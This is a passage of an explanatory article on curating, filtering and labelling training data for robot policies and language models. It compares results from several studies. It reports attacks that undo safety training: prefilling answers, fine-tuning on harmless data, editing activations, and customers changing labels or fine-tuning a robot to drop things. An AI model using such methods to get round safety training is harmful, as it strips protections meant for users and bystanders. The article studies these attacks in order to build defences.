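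| Those CUPID ranks highest | 62.8% | 77.2% | 82.0% |
| Those that add most to the variety of paths | 41.7% | 68.5% | 77.0% |

Removing a random half of the demonstrations lowered performance by 9.0 percentage points. Removing the jerkiest half lowered it by only 2.1 points, so choosing well which demonstrations to remove made up for most of the effect of having less data. Keeping only the quarter with the most varied paths lowered performance by 38.0 points, of which 17.2 came from having less data and 20.8 from which demonstrations were kept.

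Each figure is an average over three or six policies, which differ because training involves chance. To decide whether a difference is more than luck, researchers calculate a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the two selections were equally good. They usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05. But Xu and colleagues made 25 comparisons with random selection on this task alone. If none of the rules had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 about 72% of the time.

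The study made 25 comparisons, so it used the Holm correction, which sets a stricter limit for significance. The smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/25, the next below 0.05/24, and so on until one fails. Three filtering rules still beat random selection: keeping the shortest half of the demonstrations, the half with the least jerk, or the three-quarters with the lowest velocity score. No rule significantly beat training on all the data in any of the main experiments.

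The 95% confidence interval for CUPID at 75% runs from 1.5 points worse than using all the data to 6.1 points better, so curation could still bring a worthwhile gain. With only a few policies per rule, the experiment could easily miss such a gain.

### A gain that disappeared

The most sobering result concerns the way researchers test policies. Xu and colleagues had first tested each policy at several points during training, with 50 trials each time, and reported the best result. They later changed to 200 trials of the finished policy and a different random seed for the tests. For the same training seeds, the benefit of keeping the shortest 75% reversed:

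| Policy type | Test | All data | Shortest 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | original | 76.7% | 86.7% |
| Diffusion policy | revised | 80.5% | 79.5% |
| Recurrent network | original | 76.0% | 82.7% |
| Recurrent network | revised | 67.2% | 66.2% |

Sirigiri and colleagues reported the best of 20 tests, which usually exaggerates success. If a policy's true success rate is 60% throughout the later part of training, the rate measured in 50 trials will typically be off by about seven points in either direction, and the best of 20 such measurements will be around 73%. This inflates the results for both the filtered and the full data, but not necessarily by the same amount.

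That can't be the whole explanation, because the diffusion policy trained on all the data scored higher under the revised test. Three things changed at once, and the team did not test them separately. The small deficits in the revised test could easily be due to chance, so they don't show that filtering did harm. But the ten-point gain disappeared when the test changed, which is a good reason to distrust smaller gains measured only once.

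### What the variety rule kept, and what CUPID missed

The variety rule did worse than random selection in several comparisons. Three separate random subsets of 75 demonstrations gave success rates of 62.5%, 60.7% and 59.8%, compared with 41.7% for the variety rule. On the task of putting a can into a bin, the rule gave a success rate of 74.0%, compared with 94.7% for a random subset.

The demonstrations it kept partly explain this. It kept 75, of which 51 came from the least skilled operators and only two from the most skilled, and they were 50% longer than average. Wandering, hesitant paths are more varied than direct ones. But skill can't be the only factor, because two other selections matched each other in the number of demonstrations from each skill level and still had different success rates, 47.0% and 58.0%. Both used a simplified version of FAKTUAL's entropy, so they don't test the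 full method.

A policy trained on the shortest quarter of the demonstrations also did no better than one trained on a random quarter, even though 60 of the 75 shortest demonstrations came from the most skilled operators. The short demonstrations contained about 40% fewer recorded moments than average ones, so the policy reached the same level with less data. They may also have left out situations that only the slower operators got into.

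CUPID's advantage over random selection was not significant after correction, and its rankings were unstable. Xu and colleagues trained three scoring policies, which took 36 GPU-hours in total. The top 75 demonstrations from any two policies had only 27 to 29 in common, compared with about 19 expected by chance.

This does not refute the original CUPID results. Xu and colleagues tested CUPID only on the nut task, where Agia and colleagues had already found that removing almost any demonstration did harm. The largest gains in the original work came from real tasks with a definite fault in the data, such as the misleading background, while the three tasks in CuraEval had no such planted fault. On the can task, policies trained on all the data already succeeded 96.7% of the time, and on the hammer task, policies were still improving. CuraEval also used no camera images, vision-language-action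 models or real robots.

### When to remove demonstrations

Removing demonstrations is most likely to help if many are failures or empty recordings, or if a common strategy fails where the robot will work. The gains on real robots were large, but they were measured on only a handful of tasks with few trials each. When all the demonstrations succeed and differ only in how polished they are, the best-controlled experiment showed no reliable gain over keeping everything. A developer who wants to save computing can still remove a quarter of such data, or perhaps half, with a small decrease in the robot's success rate.

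Removing a large share of the demonstrations is risky. A small dataset first becomes sparser, and the rare demonstrations that a quality rule rejects may contain the only strategy that works when conditions change. In the box task, the robot needed the 40 lifting demonstrations, although they were a minority and were less smooth and less predictable than the rest.

A safety filter would usually remove far less data than these experiments did. If it removed 2% of the demonstrations, the reduced volume should hardly matter, since even removing 25% at random lowered performance on the nut task by only 3.4 points, a difference that was not significant. The greater danger is still that a filter removes every demonstration of one task, such as cutting bread. An average success rate over common tasks would not reveal that loss.

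In principle, a developer could use CUPID's scoring to find the demonstrations that encouraged a robot to do something dangerous, by setting R to −1 for trials in which it did so. This works only if the dangerous behavior occurs in the trials. If it occurs in one run out of a hundred, there is only a 22% chance of seeing it at all in 25 trials. The developer would need several hundred trials, probably in simulation or with a dummy, to collect enough cases to trace.

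## Keeping the data and marking it instead of removing it

A developer can keep a bad recording instead of removing it, and train the policy with a label that marks the recording as bad. The policy can then learn from the recording without imitating it.

In conditional training, every item gets a label c, such as "good" or "bad". The label is an extra input to the policy, and training minimises

$$-\sum_{(o,A,c)\in D} \log \pi_\theta(A \mid o, c)$$

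After training, the developer runs the policy with the label c set to "good". Weighting uses no label as input and instead multiplies each item's term in the ordinary behaviour-cloning loss by a weight w, which is small for bad items. Removing an item is the same as setting its weight to zero.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 recordings of a robot carrying a glass to a table. The glass arrives in 900 of them, and in the other 100 the gripper opens too early and drops it. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the scene looks the same in all the recordings until the gripper opens, and that a policy trained on them reproduces each behavior as often as it occurs in the data.

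| Method | Recordings used | Chance of dropping the glass |
|---|---|---|
| Plain behaviour cloning | 1,000 | 10% |
| Weighting, with w = 0.1 for drops | 1,000 | 1.1% |
| Removal | 900 | 0% |
| Conditional training, run with "good" | 1,000 | 0% |
| Conditional training, run with "bad" | 1,000 | 100% |

Removal and conditional training with "good" give equal results in the table. Conditional training has an advantage that the table leaves out, because the 100 bad recordings also show the robot finding, gripping and lifting a glass. The policy uses the same parameters under both labels, so it learns these skills from all 1,000 recordings. The drawback, shown in the last row, is that the policy has also learned to drop glasses.

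Marking, like filtering, requires somebody to decide which recordings are bad. If they miss ten of the drops, both methods produce a policy that drops the glass in 10 of 910 cases, or 1.1%. Wrongly calling a good recording bad does less damage under marking, because the policy still trains on it. But if every recording of someone holding a wine glass by the stem is labelled "bad", a policy run with the label "good" may avoid that grip almost as much as if a filter had removed those recordings.

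### The comparison in language models

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared these methods on small language models with 124 million parameters. They tried to reduce three kinds of unwanted output: toxic text, personal data such as email addresses, and Python code that broke a style guide. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of the training text, and for conditional training the team put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. All the models trained on 3.32 billion tokens, so those trained on filtered data went through their smaller datasets several times.

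With ordinary training, the average toxicity score of the models' output was 0.0141. Conditional training cut it to 0.0011. Filtering was also effective, ranking first or second at reducing each of the three kinds of unwanted output, but for personal data and code it reduced general ability more than any other method. The researchers measured general ability by how far a model's predictions differed from those of GPT-3 or a related model for code. Weighting reduced unwanted output only slightly and caused a significant loss of ability.

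Conditional training matched ordinary training on language tasks but not on writing working programs, where filtering did better. It worked best when used from the start of training. A model trained with markers throughout produced 1.3 items of personal data per 1,000 characters, compared with 1.8 for a model trained with markers only in the second half.

The same scorer labelled the training text and graded the output, so the models may partly have learned that scorer's quirks. None of the methods fully resisted adversarial prompts. When another language model searched for prompts that drew out unwanted text, the scores for such text were still rising after ten rounds with every method.

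### Rewriting harmful text with an explanation

Instead of putting a label on a harmful text, a developer can rewrite the text so that it explains the harm. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, did this on a large scale for language models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and treated them according to their score:

1. A language model rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 in styles such as a podcast or a classroom lecture, adding context and warnings.
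2. Pages with scores of 4 and 5 became conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why.
3. A language model then turned these refusals into articles about ethics, which the team called moral education.
4. In unsafe passages, the team also inserted a warning tag at random positions. When the finished model writes, a search method called SafeBeam drops the half of the possible continuations after which the tag is most likely.

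In one example, a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth becomes a conversation between a child and a parent. The published opening of the conversation explains that lynching was connected to racism but leaves out the city and the year. Rewriting can therefore lose facts too, although models trained on the rewritten text did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning as models trained on the original.

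To test safety, the team trained the finished models further on harmless school maths problems, which often weakens a model's refusals, and then sent them harmful requests.

| Training text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All pages, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
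| The same, plus warning tags | about 8% |

Rewriting alone lowered the share of harmful requests that succeeded by only about five points compared with the unchanged pages. Most of the improvement came from the refusals, the moral education and the tags, which preserve information and also show the model how to respond to a harmful request. Tags were much less effective when the team added them only in later training, and about 30% of requests succeeded. A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, found that the best time to start depends on how the model will run. Starting in the middle of pretraining was safest for ordinary text generation, and starting at the beginning was safest with SafeBeam.

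Tests by other groups have been less favourable. O'Brien and colleagues had found that the filtered versions of these models did not consistently resist further training. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), one of whom had also worked on the original project, found that changing a model's internal activations easily undid the protection from rewriting alone, but that rewriting combined with refusals and tags held up well. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) attacked the final model, SafeLM, and a model of the same size with ordinary safety training. Both refused nearly all direct harmful requests, and SafeLM had no clear advantage under stronger attacks. The two models had different training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting.

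Li and colleagues also built an artificial world of invented facts about which drugs cause which effects, so that they controlled everything a model read. They counted a text as harmless if it went from a drug to its side effect, which patients need to know, and as harmful if it went from a dangerous effect to a drug that causes it. They trained small models on different versions of this text and attacked them in two ways, by writing the first words of the model's answer for it and by training it further on harmless data.

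| Treatment of the text | Success of the first attack | Success of the second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Remove harmful texts | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewrite harmful texts as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Remove every text with a dangerous effect | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Remove harmful texts and add safety verdicts | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Removing the harmful texts failed because the models could infer the same information from the remaining data. They had learned from the harmless texts that drug B causes heart failure, and from other examples how to reverse such statements. Removing all mention of dangerous effects prevented this, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. A rewritten warning still gave the attacker the connection they needed between the drug and the effect.

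The team developed the method in the last row, which is a form of marking. A classifier adds a short verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", after every passage of the training text, and the model learns to write these verdicts about its own output and to stop after "unsafe". Accuracy on harmless questions was 75.0%. The result may not carry over to larger models or real text, and the team assumed that attackers can use and fine-tune the model only through its developer's service. Someone with a copy of the model could block the verdicts.

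### Robots that train on their failures

The policy π∗0.6, from the company Physical Intelligence, uses conditional training on real robots. Its labels apply to single movements instead of whole recordings. To produce them, Amin and colleagues trained a second model, the value function V, to predict from the camera images how many steps the robot still needs, as a negative number. For attempts that will fail, V is a large negative number. Each step also costs one point (r = −1). The advantage of a movement that takes N steps is then

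$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

If the robot is expected to need 100 more steps, and ten steps later it is expected to need only 80, the advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10. If the glass slips during those ten steps and the expected number rises to 300, the advantage is −210. The policy receives the words "Advantage: positive" with the recording when the advantage is above a threshold for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. Corrections by human experts always count as positive, on the assumption that experts correct well.

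Training leaves out the label at random, so the policy also learns how to act without one. The developers can then exaggerate the difference between the two:

$$\hat\pi(A \mid o) \;\propto\; \pi(A \mid o)\left(\frac{\pi(A \mid o, \text{good})}{\pi(A \mid o)}\right)^{\beta}$$

With β = 1, this is the ordinary policy with the label "good". In the glass example with ten mislabelled drops, β = 2 would reduce the chance of a drop from 1.1% to about 0.1%. Amin and colleagues warn that high values of β can push the robot towards extreme, aggressive movements, so they mostly adjusted the threshold instead.

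The method roughly halved the failure rate in making espresso and folding varied laundry. Weighting the same data gave a reasonable success rate on T-shirts and shorts, but the robot worked more slowly. The researchers argue that weighting works much like filtering, because it gives a large part of the data very little influence.

The experiment most relevant to safety tried to correct an earlier policy that often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. The robot trained over two rounds of 600 attempts each, without human corrections, and the failed attempts stayed in the training data with their labels. Afterward, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. This is good evidence that marking can remove a specific habit from a real robot, although the test used a single shirt in a fixed starting position.

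These labels measure speed and success, not safety. A robot that saves ten steps by swinging a knife past someone's face gets a positive advantage. To prevent this, a developer would have to subtract points for dangerous actions, which a person or a model would first have to identify.

### Labels for quality, speed and mistakes

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's next policy, which uses more detailed labels. People rate each recording's quality from 1 to 5 and mark the parts where the robot makes a mistake, and the software adds the recording's length. When the robot works, its prompt specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a speed higher than in about 85% of the task's recordings.

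The team tested whether such labels make filtering unnecessary. They sorted recordings of laundry folding by quality and speed, then trained policies on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them. Policies trained with labels kept improving as the team added worse recordings, while those trained without labels could get worse. In another experiment, removing the 20% of the robot data with the most varied tasks made the policy much worse at new tasks, while removing a random 20% did not. Labels let a developer keep such varied data even when its quality is uneven.

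A speed label also lets the developer keep recordings of slow, cautious movements that a filter for consistent speed would remove. A hospital could then ask the robot for slow movements, though the label doesn't distinguish careful movements from hesitant ones.

Other groups have developed similar methods. In *Learning from Mixed-Quality Deployment Experience for Robot Manipulation* (2026), a model called a critic estimates how well each movement will turn out and labels it good or bad, leaving doubtful ones unlabelled. When the robot runs, the policy proposes several "good" movements and the critic helps choose among them. *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (2026) describes a policy that lets users set the quality level.

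*What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (Yan, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller benefits in a more controlled comparison of weighting, filtering and conditional training. The team trained three vision-language-action models on 5,000 simulated demonstrations, then trained them further on 24 tasks. The labels reflected how steadily a demonstration made progress. With one label per demonstration, conditional training raised success from 57.4% to 58.0% for the first model, from 5.1% to 8.8% for the second and from 25.8% to 27.8% for the third. When the team repeated the training with different random seeds, conditional training beat plain behaviour cloning in six of nine cases, tied in one and lost in two.

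For the third model, keeping only the better half of the data worked better than conditional training in all four versions tested. Filtering tended to work better when it selected single moments, and conditional training when it labelled whole demonstrations. On a real robot, conditional training succeeded in 78 of 240 trials and plain behaviour cloning in 76, a negligible difference.

The two sets of results probably differ because the datasets did. Ai and colleagues included failures and robots' own attempts, and a policy that copies these without labels will learn to fail. Yan and colleagues used human demonstrations, whose main faults were hesitation and detours, so there was less to correct with labels.

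### The bad behaviour stays in the policy

A policy trained on marked data still learns the behaviour marked as undesirable. In the glass example, changing one word in the input changes the robot from never dropping the glass to always dropping it, and several things can go wrong with that word.

The label may have been wrong during training, just as a quality score rated the useful lifting demonstrations too low in the box task. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may undervalue preparation and recovery, which bring little immediate progress. A recording of a robot waiting for a person's hand to move away could also get a low label, because the robot makes no progress while it waits. Running the policy at the highest quality would then discourage the robot from waiting.

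A user may also change the label. In π0.7 the label is ordinary text in the prompt, and the policy with adjustable quality is designed to let users change it. A company can prevent this by setting the label in software that customers can't access.

Further training is harder to control. Since October 2026, customers in a trial programme have been able to fine-tune Physical Intelligence's models on their own data. A customer could use this to teach a robot that dropping things is good. Yan and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also change what a label does. Asking the second model for the highest quality lowered its success rate by 2.4 percentage points after fine-tuning without labels, but raised it by 1.9 points after fine-tuning with labels. The third model showed the opposite pattern. These are small changes in competence, but a developer who relies on a label to prevent injuries can't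 assume that it will still work after a customer has trained the model.

Removal protects better against this, at least for specialised knowledge, since the models trained without dangerous biology resisted further training much better than models with a protection added afterwards. The protection is incomplete, as the artificial drug world showed. For many physical actions removal offers hardly any protection, because a user who wants a robot to drop a glass can tell it to open the gripper.

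### Which harms to remove and which to mark

Removal is better when the robot doesn't need the information and a single failure of the label would be very serious. Instructions for making a virus more infectious are the clearest case, because anyone who gets around the label can get them from a model that has learned them.

Private recordings from people's homes are better removed than marked, because a robot can't reveal an address it never learned. In the experiment by Korbak and colleagues, a language model trained on marked data still produced about one item of personal data per 770 characters, although this count includes many ordinary names.

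Marking is better for clumsy or careless behaviour, such as spilling, dropping things or holding out a knife blade-first. This knowledge is no secret, and the recordings contain useful movements. The robot also needs to recognise these dangers, which is difficult if a filter has removed every example. However, marking is a good choice only if the labels are reliable, users can't change them, and later training keeps them.

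Safety information in text often falls between these cases. A page about mixing bleach and ammonia can keep its warning about the toxic gas without including instructions for producing more of it. A malicious user gains little from the warning, since almost every household already has it on a bleach label.

For recordings of serious violence or injury, a developer could combine the two methods by leaving the recordings out of the policy's training data and using them to train a separate model, similar to the value function in π∗0.6, to recognise dangerous movements. This model could then reject such movements before the robot carries them out. If a customer removed the model, the policy would still never have been trained on those movements.
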